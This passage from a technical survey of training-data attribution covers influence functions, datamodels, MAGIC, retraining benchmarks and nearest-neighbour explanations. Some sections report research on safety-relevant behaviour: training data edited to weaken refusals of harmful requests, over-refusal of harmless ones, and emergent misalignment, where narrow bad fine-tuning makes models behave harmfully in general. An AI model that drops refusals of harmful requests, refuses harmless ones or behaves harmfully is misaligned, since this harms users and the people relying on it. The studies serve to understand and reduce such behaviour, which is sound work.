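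Sindlinger and colleagues consider this family the most faithful, in theory, to the true curvature of the three approaches they tested; the others were TrackStar and plain gradient similarity. But *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), which applied EK-FAC to large language models, also uses damping and the Gauss–Newton matrix. It therefore estimates the PBRF, so its scores would not match retraining even if the inverse were exact.

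### Models fitted to many retrainings: datamodels

*Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) estimates influence by training many models instead of relying on theory. It trains each model on a random subset of the data. For a given query, it then fits a linear model that predicts a trained model's output from the examples in its subset, and each example's coefficient is its influence score.

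Fit B's training set has only seven non-empty subsets, so we can train a model on each. The models trained with (3, 6) predict 2.17 on average and those trained without it predict 1.20, a difference of 0.97. This is larger than the leave-one-out effect of 0.77 because a point has more influence when there are fewer others. Datamodels use the results of actual retraining, but they measure a point's average effect over smaller training sets.

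Accurate datamodels can take tens or hundreds of thousands of training runs. Park and colleagues report that TRAK predicts the effects of removing data about as well as datamodels do, with less than a hundredth of the computation on average.

### Differentiating through the training run: SOURCE and MAGIC

It is possible to keep TracIn's pushes and also track what later steps do to them. Suppose example z took part in step s of a run with T steps. The estimated effect of leaving it out of that step on the loss for a query is

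η_s · ∇ℓ(query, θ_T)ᵀ [ Π (I − η_t H_t) ] ∇ℓ(z, θ_s)

where the product covers all the steps after s and I is the identity matrix. In Fit B with a learning rate of 0.01, each later step leaves 1 − 0.28 = 72% of an earlier push. In a long run, the remains of all the pushes from (3, 6) add up to 0.01 · 6.43 / 0.28 = 0.23, the same change in slope that the influence function gave.

SOURCE saves computation by dividing training into segments and treating the gradients and curvature as steady within each one. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the derivative exactly. It fixes the starting parameters and the order of the examples, then goes through the recorded run from the last step to the first, adding up each example's contribution at every step. For a run of T steps, this takes about T + T log T training steps.

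The derivative is exact, but predicting what happens without a point is an extrapolation. For Fit B, MAGIC would also predict 1.70 instead of 1.20. Extrapolation works much better when each point is a small part of a large dataset. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% samples of an image classifier's training data, MAGIC's predicted losses had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, compared with about 0.25 for the better of TRAK and EK-FAC. The predictions became less accurate as they removed more of the data, up to 20%. The comparison favours MAGIC somewhat, because the test used one training run and the other methods aim to predict the average over many.

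MAGIC also requires smooth training, meaning that small changes in the examples' weights have regular effects. Standard training routines often aren't smooth, and adapting them can take work. One workaround is to treat the model after a few hundred steps as the starting point, but then the data used in those steps gets no scores.

Methods of this kind that use less compute can be inaccurate when they assume the wrong training procedure. Many assume plain gradient descent, although most modern models are trained with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's steps using a running record of past gradients. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) corrected this mismatch in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*. For a small convolutional network, this correction raised the rank correlation with retraining from 0.12 to 0.51. At a learning rate ten times higher, the correlation was only 0.09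 even with the correction, because larger steps make the straight-line approximation less accurate.

### Reversing the question

The influence formula for effects on the loss is symmetric, so swapping the training example and the query gives the same number. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) use a related idea in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. They train two copies of a language model for ten steps each, one to make a generated text more likely and the other to make it less likely. They then rank the training examples by how much their loss differs between the two copies. Scoring requires only each training example's loss, not its gradient. The ranking ignores the sign of the difference, so it doesn't show whether an example made the text more or less likely.

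### Costs, software and scale

| Method | Keeps | Drops | Main computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | Gradients at several stages of training | Curvature | Gradients for every example at each checkpoint |
| TRAK | Shortened gradients from several models | Fine detail, leverage, training order | Several models, plus gradients for each |
| TrackStar | Directions of shortened gradients | Gradient size, training order | A pass to fit the curvature, then scoring |
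| EK-FAC | Curvature within each layer | Links between layers, training order | Two passes to fit the curvature, then scoring |
| Datamodels | Results of real retraining | Interactions between examples | Thousands of training runs or more |
| SOURCE | An approximate training run | Changes within each segment | Gradients and curvature for each segment |
| MAGIC | One exact training run | Anything beyond a straight-line extrapolation | 3 to 5 times the training cost per query |

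The best method depends on the number of queries. For one query on the image classifier, MAGIC took 15 minutes on a single A100 processor, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. But MAGIC must repeat its full computation for every query, while the total time for the other two hardly changes, so they become faster overall somewhere between 20 and 100 queries. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) addresses this problem by treating the effects of all training examples on all queries as a single matrix to be recovered.

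Several software packages can now compute influence for large language models. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, compare their package with LogIX, Kronfluence and Bergson. Their package saves memory by storing a layer's gradient as the layer's inputs and output gradients when these are smaller than the full matrix. For a text of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, this takes about 4 million numbers instead of 17 million. The package chooses the form that needs fewer resources for each layer and operation. On average, it processed 3.2 times as many examples per second as the fastest competitor.

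With four H200 processors, dattri-LLM ran gradient similarity, K-FAC and EK-FAC on a 110-billion-parameter model. Each run scored only 512 training sequences of 512 tokens, about 260,000 tokens in total. Model size is therefore no longer the obstacle, but scoring all the data behind such a model would take far more computation. For the same reason, Sindlinger and colleagues scored samples of about 5 million sentences, even though their models were much smaller.

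Liu and colleagues tested the AdamW correction by Deng and colleagues on GPT-2. The correction matched retraining about as well as MAGIC and took less time.

### Duplicates and group effects

To estimate the influence of a group of examples, such as everything from one website, people usually add up the scores of its members. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) notes that for influence functions this follows from the linear approximation. Adding scores also makes it easy to find the most influential group of a given size, which is simply the examples with the highest scores. But real effects don't add up this way. For example, removing one of two identical points may change the model little because the other remains, while removing both can change it a lot.

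Suppose the training data for Fit B contains (3, 6) twice:

| Copies of (3, 6), alongside (1, 1) and (2, 2) | Prediction at x = 1.2 |
|---|---|
| None | 1.20 |
| One | 1.97 |
| Two | 2.14 |

Removing either copy lowers the prediction by only 0.17, because the other copy remains. The two leave-one-out effects add up to 0.34, but removing both copies lowers the prediction by 0.94. The influence function is even further off, at 0.10 for each copy. Each copy of a passage that appears hundreds of times in the training data can therefore have almost no leave-one-out effect, even if the model would behave quite differently without any of them. LOCO has the same problem with exact copies of a feature.

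When we add data, summing the scores overestimates the effect instead. Adding either copy alone raises the prediction from 1.20 by 0.77, for a sum of 1.54, but adding both raises it by only 0.94. This is why *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) warns that additive scores over-count near-duplicates, and why picking the highest-scoring examples for a training set tends to select many similar ones.

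Training on random subsets helps, because some subsets contain only one of the copies. A copy's effect is 0.77 when the other copy is absent and 0.17 when it is present. If the other copy is absent half the time, the average effect is 0.47, and the two copies' averages add up to the correct 0.94. The Shapley value is defined by the same averaging. Park and colleagues give duplicates as a reason for training TRAK's models on subsets. However, 0.47 greatly overstates the effect of removing just one copy.

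Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for each pair of examples in the group:

change in target ≈ sum of single effects + ½ Σ u_iᵀ H_f u_j

Here u_i is the estimated shift in the parameters from removing example i, and H_f is the curvature of the target, such as the loss on a test example. By this estimate, similar examples are redundant if they have the same label and complementary if they have different labels. On six combinations of datasets and models, these estimates followed the results of retraining without whole groups much more closely than simple sums did.

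The correction doesn't solve the problem of the two copies in Fit B. The prediction at 1.2 is a linear function of the slope, so H_f is zero and the extra term vanishes. All the error comes from the estimated shift in the slope, which Heo and colleagues still calculate by adding single shifts. Earlier work by Basu and colleagues corrects that estimate instead, but their correction became less accurate on non-linear models.

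## Whether influence scores find the right training data

We can check influence scores in three ways. One is to retrain the model without some of the data and see whether the scores predicted the change. Another is to see whether the top-ranked examples contain what the model needed to learn. The third is to edit those examples and see whether the model changes as intended. The same scores can pass one check and fail another.

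This happened when Park and colleagues used TRAK to trace facts in a language model with 300 million parameters. Their benchmark lists the training examples that support each fact. BM25, a standard search-engine score that counts shared words and gives rare words more weight, was better than TRAK at finding the listed examples. But when they retrained the model without the examples TRAK ranked highest, its accuracy on the facts fell further than when they retrained it without the listed examples.

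### Predicting the effect of retraining

The usual measure of how well scores predict retraining is the linear datamodeling score (LDS):

1. Choose random subsets of the training data, all the same size, and train a model on each.
2. Record each model's output on one query.
3. Predict each output by adding up the influence scores of the examples in its subset.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, then average over many queries.

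An LDS of 1 means the scores always rank the retrained models correctly, and 0 means they do no better than chance. Fit B has three subsets of two points. The influence function's scores at x = 1.2 are −0.06 for (1, 1), −0.22 for (2, 2) and +0.28 for (3, 6). A positive score means that including the point raises the prediction.

| Points kept | Sum of scores | Prediction after retraining |
|---|---|---|
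| (1, 1) and (2, 2) | −0.28 | 1.20 |
| (2, 2) and (3, 6) | 0.06 | 2.03 |
| (1, 1) and (3, 6) | 0.22 | 2.28 |

The sums are in the same order as the actual predictions, so the LDS is 1. But the sums span only 0.50, while the actual predictions span 1.08. A method can therefore get a perfect LDS and still badly underestimate how much the training data affect the predictions.

Results for neural networks are much lower. Park and colleagues tested TRAK on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, by training five models on each of 100 random halves of the data and averaging their outputs. TRAK's LDS was about 0.36 when it used 100 independently trained models, and 0.33 when it used saved copies from five training runs. In another test, the LDS was 0.10 when the scores came from models that had seen the data only once, and 0.31 when they came from models trained for 25 passes. TRAK's scores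 had a correlation of 0.26 with those of datamodels, which come from actual retraining. The correlations for two older methods, influence functions and TracIn, were 0.03 and 0.00.

These figures can't be compared directly with the 0.96 reported earlier for MAGIC, because in that test Ilyas and Engstrom removed only 1% of the data rather than half, and used a single training run. They ran a similar test on Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on examples of instructions and answers. With 1% of the examples removed, MAGIC scored 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. The predictions of those two methods were also wrong by more than a factor of ten, an error that the LDS doesn't measure.

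Before any of these methods existed, Samyadeep Basu, Phillip Pope and Soheil Feizi found in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021) that influence function estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deep ones. Accuracy also depended on the network's width, how strongly training penalized large parameters, and which prediction they examined. The work by Bae and colleagues described earlier explains part of this, since for a neural network the formula estimates something other than the effect of retraining.

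### Randomness between training runs

Even a perfect method can't predict everything about a retrained model, because two runs on the same data give different models. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected error accordingly:

expected squared error = (prediction − average outcome)² + variance of the outcome

The average and the variance are taken over the random choices in training. A better influence method can reduce only the first term, because the second has nothing to do with which data the model saw.

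Randomness in retraining matters most for single examples, whose effects are usually small. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) showing that the leave-one-out effect is highly sensitive to this randomness. If the effect of removing one document is smaller than the usual difference between two runs, researchers can't check its score by retraining once. They can average over several runs, as Park and colleagues did with five models per subset, or hold the randomness fixed, as MAGIC does.

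Deng and colleagues study the errors that remain when the run is fixed. Their test leaves an example out of one training step, repeats every later step as before, and compares the actual change in loss with the estimate. They divide the errors into three kinds: a formula that doesn't match the real training procedure, approximations in the calculation, and hardware effects such as rounding. The most important mismatch is the one described earlier, between plain gradient descent and AdamW. Correcting it raised the rank correlation with the measured effects in every setting they tried:

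| Model | Learning rate | Plain gradient descent assumed | AdamW accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Most of the remaining error came from the straight-line approximation. The size of this error depends on the learning rate and on how many training steps follow the one in question, so the scores are least reliable for examples the model saw early in a long run. Deng and colleagues derive a formula that estimates the error for each example without retraining. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors, so a user could identify the least reliable scores. The same reasoning applies when influence is used to choose training data. Choosing examples by their effect over the next few steps often worked at least as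 well as choosing them by their estimated effect on the final model.

### Grammar with known sources

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether high-scoring examples contain what the model learned. They trained one model on all the data and another on the data without the sentences containing a chosen grammatical pattern or fact. If only the first model got a question right, they concluded that it had learned the answer from the removed sentences. They then checked how many of the ten highest-scoring examples for that question came from those sentences.

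The models followed the design of GPT-2 and trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text. The grammar questions came in pairs of one correct and one incorrect sentence, and the researchers ranked training examples by the influence on the correct sentence minus the influence on the incorrect one. For the largest training set, the shares of the top ten that contained the pattern were:

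| Pattern | Example pair | Questions | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 69 | 77% | 78% | 86% | Below K-FAC |
| Words that need a negative or similar context | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 33 | 35% | 45% | 51% | Below K-FAC |
| Word order after "which" | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 191 | 37% | 15% | 50% | Similar to K-FAC |
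| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 354 | 12% | 20% | 30% | 100% |

K-FAC was the best influence method for all four patterns, but its results ranged from 86% to 30%. BM25 scored perfectly on reflexives, but the test suited word matching. The sentences in each reflexive pair differ only in the pronoun, so subtracting one BM25 score from the other amounts to a search for "himself". Sindlinger and colleagues had also used word forms to decide which sentences contained a reflexive. Still, a method that finds the right sentences only 30% of the time would be a poor choice when a word search finds them all.

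Many of K-FAC's apparent misses were related to the pattern. A sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it could help a model learn that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. The hits were often literal matches. For reflexives, 96% contained the same pronoun as the question.

These figures somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because someone investigating a real output rarely has a matching incorrect sentence. When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked examples by their influence on the correct sentence alone, the results were similar for "there" and "which" but much worse for the other two patterns. The labels are also imperfect. In a hand-checked sample, only 62% of the sentences the filter marked as having the "which" pattern had it, and the filter missed 38% of the sentences that did.

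### Facts and single names

Facts were harder to trace to training data. Sindlinger and colleagues used facts that link two names, such as Paris and France, and counted a training sentence as a hit only if it contained both names. At best, 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences were hits for the model trained on openly licensed text, and 26% for one trained on Wikipedia. Random picks would do far worse, since the sentences removed for all the facts together made up only about 1% of either collection. TrackStar was the best method here, with K-FAC close behind.

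For the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top-ten sentences contained only one of the two names, and 19% contained both. In an overlapping category, 22% were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame the fragments on rescaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text as much weight as a full paragraph.

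A sentence that mentions only Paris may still be a valid result, because frequent mentions of a name can make a model more likely to give it as an answer, whatever the question. The retraining results suggest that models often answer without a direct source. Of the 659 facts that the full Wikipedia model knew, the model trained without the supporting sentences still got 398 right. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore tested the influence methods only on the other 261. The single-name sentences may be a reasonable answer for an engineer who wants to know why the model favours "Paris", but they are little use to someone looking for the source of a claim.

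BM25 did worse than the best influence method on facts, mainly because the score for a false statement was subtracted from the score for the correct one. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ in one word, so the difference in their BM25 scores reflects only that word, and any sentence about France scores well. BM25 improved substantially when Sindlinger and colleagues used the correct statement alone. They also cite two earlier studies in which BM25 beat influence methods at finding sentences that state a fact, so an ordinary search is a good place to start when looking for such sentences.

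### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

People who compute influence scores often want to change the model. The test of whether the scores help with this that needs the least compute is to take one more training step on the top-ranked examples and measure how much the probability of the original output changes. Berdoz and colleagues did this with the top ten examples for texts that a small model had generated about Wikipedia subjects. The average change was 9% for random examples, 9% for TrackStar, 57% for BM25 and 78% for their own method, which trains on the output and looks for changes in the training examples' losses. But a step on any closely similar text will affect the output, even if the model learned nothing from that text the first time. They also retrained without the top-ranked examples for four passages from a model of literary texts. The loss rose most when they removed the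 examples their own method had ranked highest, but four passages are too few to support a firm conclusion.

A larger experiment gives a less encouraging picture of deletion. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, fine-tuned four open language models with one to seven billion parameters. They wanted to influence how often a model declines to answer a question that has no known answer, such as when AI will take over the world. Using EK-FAC, they ranked the fine-tuning examples by their estimated effect on this behaviour. They took 2.5% of the data from each end of the ranking, made one of three changes, and retrained from the same starting model with the examples in the same order:

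- **Deletion:** remove the examples.
- **Upweighting:** count each example twice.
- **Rewriting:** keep each question but replace its answer, either with a refusal to guess or with a confident reply.

Influence functions are meant to estimate the effects of deleting or upweighting training examples, but both changes had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Using other weights didn't help. Rewriting examples worked in both directions on all four models, and worked better on influential examples than on random ones.

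Luo and colleagues found similar results when they studied refusals of harmful requests in a seven-billion-parameter model. The table gives the model's scores on HarmBench, a safety benchmark where higher is safer. The unchanged model scored 0.841. "Strengthens" and "weakens" refer to the original examples' effect on refusal, as predicted by the influence scores.

| Change | Strengthens refusal | Weakens refusal | Random examples |
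|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Upweight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite to refuse | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

If the influence scores were right, deleting the two kinds of example should have had opposite effects, but the results were identical. Upweighting either kind moved the score in the opposite direction from the one predicted. These differences may be noise, since deleting random examples changed the score more than deleting either influential group did. One possible reason the effects are so small is that the remaining 97.5% of the data may include examples that affect the model in the same way as the deleted ones. Similarly, if Fit B's training data contained a duplicate of (3, 6), the duplicate would largely make up for the loss of the original.

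Rewriting answers to comply with harmful requests had a large effect even on random examples, so the new answers account for much of the effect. Choosing influential examples added to the effect on HarmBench but made almost no difference on another set of harmful prompts, where the scores were 0.334 for the examples predicted to strengthen refusal and 0.346 for random ones. Rewriting answers to refuse also made the model refuse many more harmless requests. When Luo and colleagues did this to the examples predicted to strengthen refusal, the score on a test of needless refusals fell from 0.516 to 0.252, where a lower score means more needless refusals.

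Luo and colleagues point out that rewriting an answer doesn't test the influence function's own prediction, because the new answer has a different gradient. It shows that the ranking finds questions where a different answer would change the model's behaviour. That is useful to a developer who can edit the data, but it doesn't establish that the original answers caused the behaviour.

### Scoring data against a trait

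Ordinary influence scores explain the loss on a particular text, so they can reflect anything in it. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a question about revenge with violent advice, phrased in terms of identity checks, privacy and speech laws. The training examples that ordinary influence functions ranked highest were about topics such as legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

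Concept Influence replaces the loss with a trait. The researchers first find a direction v in the network's internal numbers that corresponds to the trait, such as "evil" or flattery. With a for the internal numbers at one layer, vᵀa measures how strongly the trait is present in a response. The score of a training example z is then

∇(vᵀa)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

The influence function is the same as before, but the quantity to explain is vᵀa. For the revenge question, the top examples were now about crime, conspiracy theories and historical oppression.

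Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. They built four datasets, covering medical advice, computer code, opinions and solutions to maths problems, each half harmless and half bad. They ranked the examples by score, removed the top ones, retrained the model, and had another language model rate how evil its answers were. Removing the top-ranked examples lowered the rating substantially in every setting, and Concept Influence outperformed ordinary influence functions. Training on only the top 10% to 20% could make a model behave far worse than training on everything. For insecure code, the rating was about 10 out of 100, compared with about 1 after training on the full dataset.

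Deletion may have worked here, unlike in the study by Luo and colleagues, because the datasets were designed for it. Half of the examples were bad, and removing enough of them left little in the data to produce the bad behaviour. In an ordinary fine-tuning set, useful and harmful effects are less concentrated in particular examples.

Kowal and colleagues also tested real conversations between people and an assistant. Fine-tuning on all of them raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but it also raised its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. The best result came from a simpler method, the vector filter, which runs each training example through the original model and measures how strongly the trait is present. Training on the 5% of conversations with the lowest trait scores gave the same instruction score of 67, with an evil rating of 0.8. The filter was also about 20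 times as fast as Concept Influence. However, it sometimes failed completely on the maths problems, whose mistakes don't look evil.

The vector filter chose better data by measuring what each example contains, without taking training into account. A successful filtering experiment is therefore weak evidence that a score measures influence, because a good classifier of harmful text could produce the same result.

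### Conclusions about how large models generalise

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues used top-ranked training text as evidence of how large language models generalise. They applied EK-FAC to models with up to 52 billion parameters and read the highest-scoring passages for a range of outputs. These passages mostly shared words with the output in smaller models, while in larger models they were more often related in theme and sometimes in another language. They concluded that generalisation becomes more abstract as models grow, but also found that a passage's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases came in the reverse order.

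Ruis and colleagues (2025) compared the training documents that influenced answers to factual questions and reasoning problems, using models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For factual questions, the answer often appeared in highly influential documents. For reasoning problems it usually didn't, and the top documents tended to show how to solve that kind of problem, for example with a formula or code. The same documents were often influential for many problems of one type. Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models had learned general procedures from these documents, rather than retrieving answers they had seen.

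The later tests give some support to the trend with size. Sindlinger and colleagues found that as the training data and model grew, fewer of the top examples for reflexives contained a reflexive and more contained related constructions. But their largest model had only 356 million parameters, and they trained only one model for each setting.

It is riskier to conclude from a document's low rank that a model didn't learn something from it. For the 261 Wikipedia facts, retraining had shown that the removed sentences mattered, but most of the top-ranked sentences contained only one of the two names, so a reader could easily have concluded that direct statements of the facts played little part. Sindlinger and colleagues report that in the study by Ruis and colleagues, the documents supporting a fact were among the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases. So if an answer is missing from the top documents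 for a reasoning problem, that is weak evidence that the model never used it.

The contrast between facts and reasoning is better evidence than any single list, because the same method produced both results. However, K-FAC's precision ranged from 30% to 86% across four grammatical patterns, so a difference between two kinds of question may partly reflect what the method is good at finding. Ruis and colleagues also scored only a sample of the training data, so the ranking excludes any document outside it. The top documents are a reasonable source of hypotheses about how a model generalises, but testing whether it needed the worked solutions would require retraining it without them.

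## Nearest neighbours as explanations

A nearest-neighbour explanation shows the training examples most similar to the case being explained, with their labels. A doctor might see the five most similar earlier patients and what happened to each. The search requires no retraining, but it doesn't check whether those patients' records affected the prediction.

Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, trace the idea back to the *Book of Optics*, which the scholar Alhazen wrote in the early 11th century. The user has to choose a representation φ, which turns each example into a list of numbers, and a distance between such lists. The neighbours of x are then the k training points with the smallest distance

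‖φ(x) − φ(x_i)‖

### Choosing a representation and a distance

The simplest representation is the raw input. This works badly for images because two photographs of the same dog can differ at almost every pixel. People often instead use the numbers that a trained network computes at one of its layers.

Model A shows how much this can matter. Suppose a network first computes x1 and 2·x2·x3 in a hidden layer, then adds them. At the input (1, 1, 1), where the output is 3, three other inputs compare as follows:

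| Input | Model's output | Distance between raw inputs | Distance in the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, −1) | 3 | 2.83 | 0 |
| (−1, 1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 4 |

The point (1, −1, −1) is the farthest of the three from (1, 1, 1) when distance is measured on the raw inputs. In the hidden layer the two points coincide, because the network treats them identically. Hidden-layer distance is the better choice for describing the model, but a doctor might be puzzled to see a "most similar" patient who differs on two of three measurements.

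The way of comparing the lists also matters. Besides distance, common choices are the dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds them up, and cosine similarity, which is the dot product after scaling both lists to the same length. For Fit B at x = 1.2:

| Training point | Distance | Product of inputs | Product of gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.2 | 1.2 | −1.5 |
| (2, 2) | 0.8 | 2.4 | −6.2 |
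| (3, 6) | 1.8 | 3.6 | 7.7 |

The last column multiplies the prediction's gradient by the training point's push on the slope. The nearest point is (1, 1), but both products rank (3, 6) first. The product of inputs does so only because 3 is the largest input. Cosine similarity between the inputs can't distinguish the points, because one-number lists with the same sign always have a cosine of 1. The product of gradients agrees with the earlier retraining results, in which removing (3, 6) moved the prediction most.

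For text, people can use BM25, the word-matching score described earlier. Each repetition of a word adds less to the score than the one before, and BM25 lowers the scores of long documents. It doesn't use the model, so it returns the same neighbours for every model trained on the same text.

### Models that predict from neighbours

In some models, the nearest neighbours determine the output. If we replace Fit B's line with a model that copies the label of the nearest training point, the prediction at 1.2 is 1, the label of (1, 1). Removing (3, 6) would not change this prediction, but removing (1, 1) would change it to 2. The line does not use nearness to make its prediction, so pointing to (1, 1) as the nearest neighbour is only a comparison made afterwards.

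Chen and Shah suggest looking at the neighbours a nearest-neighbour model used when it makes a wrong prediction, because this often shows how to improve the representation or the distance. They also describe decision trees, random forests and boosted trees as weighted nearest-neighbour methods that learn their own distance. A simple tree predicts the average label of the training records in the same leaf, so those records contribute directly to the prediction. Records in other leaves can also affect it, because they helped determine where the tree splits.

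Even when the neighbours decide the output, a user may want to know which features decided it. With two classes and k = 3, a nearest-neighbour classifier picks the class whose second-closest example is nearer. It therefore compares the distances to an example u from one class and an example v from the other:

‖x − v‖² − ‖x − u‖² = 2(u − v)ᵀ(x − m)

where m is the midpoint between u and v. The right-hand side is a sum with one term for each feature, and a feature on which u and v agree contributes nothing. Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, use such comparisons to rewrite the classifier as a small neural network that makes the same decisions, then divide its output among the features. This takes about as much computation as two ordinary predictions.

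### Deep k-nearest neighbours

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, add neighbours to a network that someone has already trained, and use their labels to judge how far to trust a prediction:

1. Run the new input through the network and record the numbers at each layer.
2. At each layer, find the k training examples with the most similar numbers and note their labels.
3. For each possible label, count the neighbours across all layers that have a different label.
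4. Compare this count with the counts for correctly labelled examples kept out of training. The share of those examples with a count at least as high is the support for the label.
5. Predict the label with the most support. Its support is called the prediction's credibility.

Suppose 40 of an image's neighbours have a label other than "cat", and only 3% of the held-out examples have 40 or more neighbours whose labels differ from their own. The support for "cat" is then 3%, which suggests that the training data contain little like this image.

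Papernot and McDaniel tested the method with k = 75 on handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs. It was about as accurate as the original networks, with differences of at most 0.3 percentage points. They then gave the networks images unlike their training data, on which a good measure of confidence should be low:

| Training images | Test images | Network's average confidence | Average credibility |
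|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Letters | 33% | 6% |
| Handwritten digits | Rotated digits | 31% | 9% |
| House numbers | Animals and objects | 52% | 15% |
| House numbers | Rotated house numbers | 33% | 18% |

A prediction with low credibility can still be correct. Credibility is calibrated on ordinary held-out examples, so a warning threshold of 10% could also flag up to about a tenth of ordinary inputs.

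The method only partly protected against images that attackers had altered slightly to fool the network. Two attacks each reduced the network's accuracy on house numbers to 4.7%. The neighbours' labels gave the right answer for 80.5% of the images from one attack but only 17.9% from the other, although most of the wrong answers had low credibility.

Papernot and McDaniel also used neighbours to investigate a known mistake. A popular image classifier had labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball", and earlier researchers had presented this as a sign of racial bias. The ten nearest training images with that label showed seven black and three white players, often with a similar ball in the air. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped out the ball, the prediction changed to "racket" and the neighbours were all white tennis players on grass. They concluded that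 the ball had contributed to the mistake, perhaps along with skin colour. The neighbours suggested this explanation, but cropping the photograph provided the evidence for it. The search covered only training images with the predicted label, so it could not have found neighbours with other labels.

### Minimal tests for similarity measures

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, compared 14 similarity measures on six datasets of images, text and tables. They proposed three tests that any measure should pass:

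- **Model randomisation:** as with saliency maps, the explanation (here the ranking of training examples) should change when random parameters replace the trained ones.
- **Identical class:** the most similar example should have the label that the model predicted.
- **Identical subclass:** the researchers merge the original classes at random into two large ones and train on those. The most similar example should still come from the same original class.

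The last two columns below give the average share of test cases that passed:

| Similarity measure | Passed randomisation | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw inputs | No | 62% | 64% |
| Distance in the last hidden layer | Yes | 88% | 63% |
| Cosine in the last hidden layer | Yes | 89% | 64% |
| Cosine across all hidden layers | No | 87% | 74% |
| Dot product in the last hidden layer | No | 58% | 28% |
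| Influence function | Yes | 37% | 31% |
| Dot product of gradients | Yes | 70% | 40% |
| Cosine of gradients | Yes | 99.6% | 75% |

Dot products and influence functions did badly because a few training examples have very large gradients or hidden-layer values. These examples ranked highest for many test cases, whatever their class, just as (3, 6) has the largest product in Fit B. Cosine similarity removes this advantage.

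Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine of gradients, but its near-perfect score on the class test is largely due to how it uses labels. The gradient of the loss depends on the label, and for a new case the method uses the model's predicted label. For a simple linear classifier, the measure equals the cosine between the two prediction errors times the cosine between the two inputs. The first factor can be negative only when the labels differ. The measure therefore tends to find examples that support the prediction even when the prediction is wrong.

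Requiring neighbours to share the predicted label conflicts with using them as a warning. Deep k-nearest neighbours detects unreliable predictions by disagreement among the neighbours' labels, so the search must be able to return examples with other labels. The cosine of gradients is suited to finding a plausible precedent for a prediction, while similarity in a hidden layer is suited to judging whether to doubt it.

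The influence function's low scores aren't necessarily a flaw either, because the dog pictures that helped Koh and Liang's network recognize a fish would have failed the class test. The subclass test is fairer to measures that ignore labels, since the training labels don't reveal the original classes. On that test, the cosine of gradients scored barely higher than the cosine across all layers.

Researchers can also improve the representation used to find neighbours. *NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026) describes each image by separate contributions to the network's prediction instead of by the network's internal numbers. On a collection of small photographs, this raised the average share of neighbours in the same class as the image from 65% to 71%.

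### Word-for-word matches in training text

Language models can have trillions of words of training text, far more than current influence methods can score. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, present a tool that instead looks for exact matches between a model's answer and its training text. It works with the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, whose training data are public:

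1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
2. Estimate how unusual each stretch is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens. Keep the most unusual ones, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents that contain each stretch.
4. Rank the documents by their BM25 score against the whole prompt and answer.

The search is fast because an index lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. The program can then look up a phrase as one would look up a word in a dictionary. For one of the models, the index covers 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Tracing an answer of about 450 tokens takes around 4.5 seconds.

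One use of the tool is checking facts. When a model stated that Seattle's Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the tool found the same words in the training data, and the user could open the original web page to judge its reliability. But many of the documents it finds are only loosely relevant. Another language model rated their relevance from 0 to 3, and the average score was 1.82 for the top document and 1.50 for the top five.

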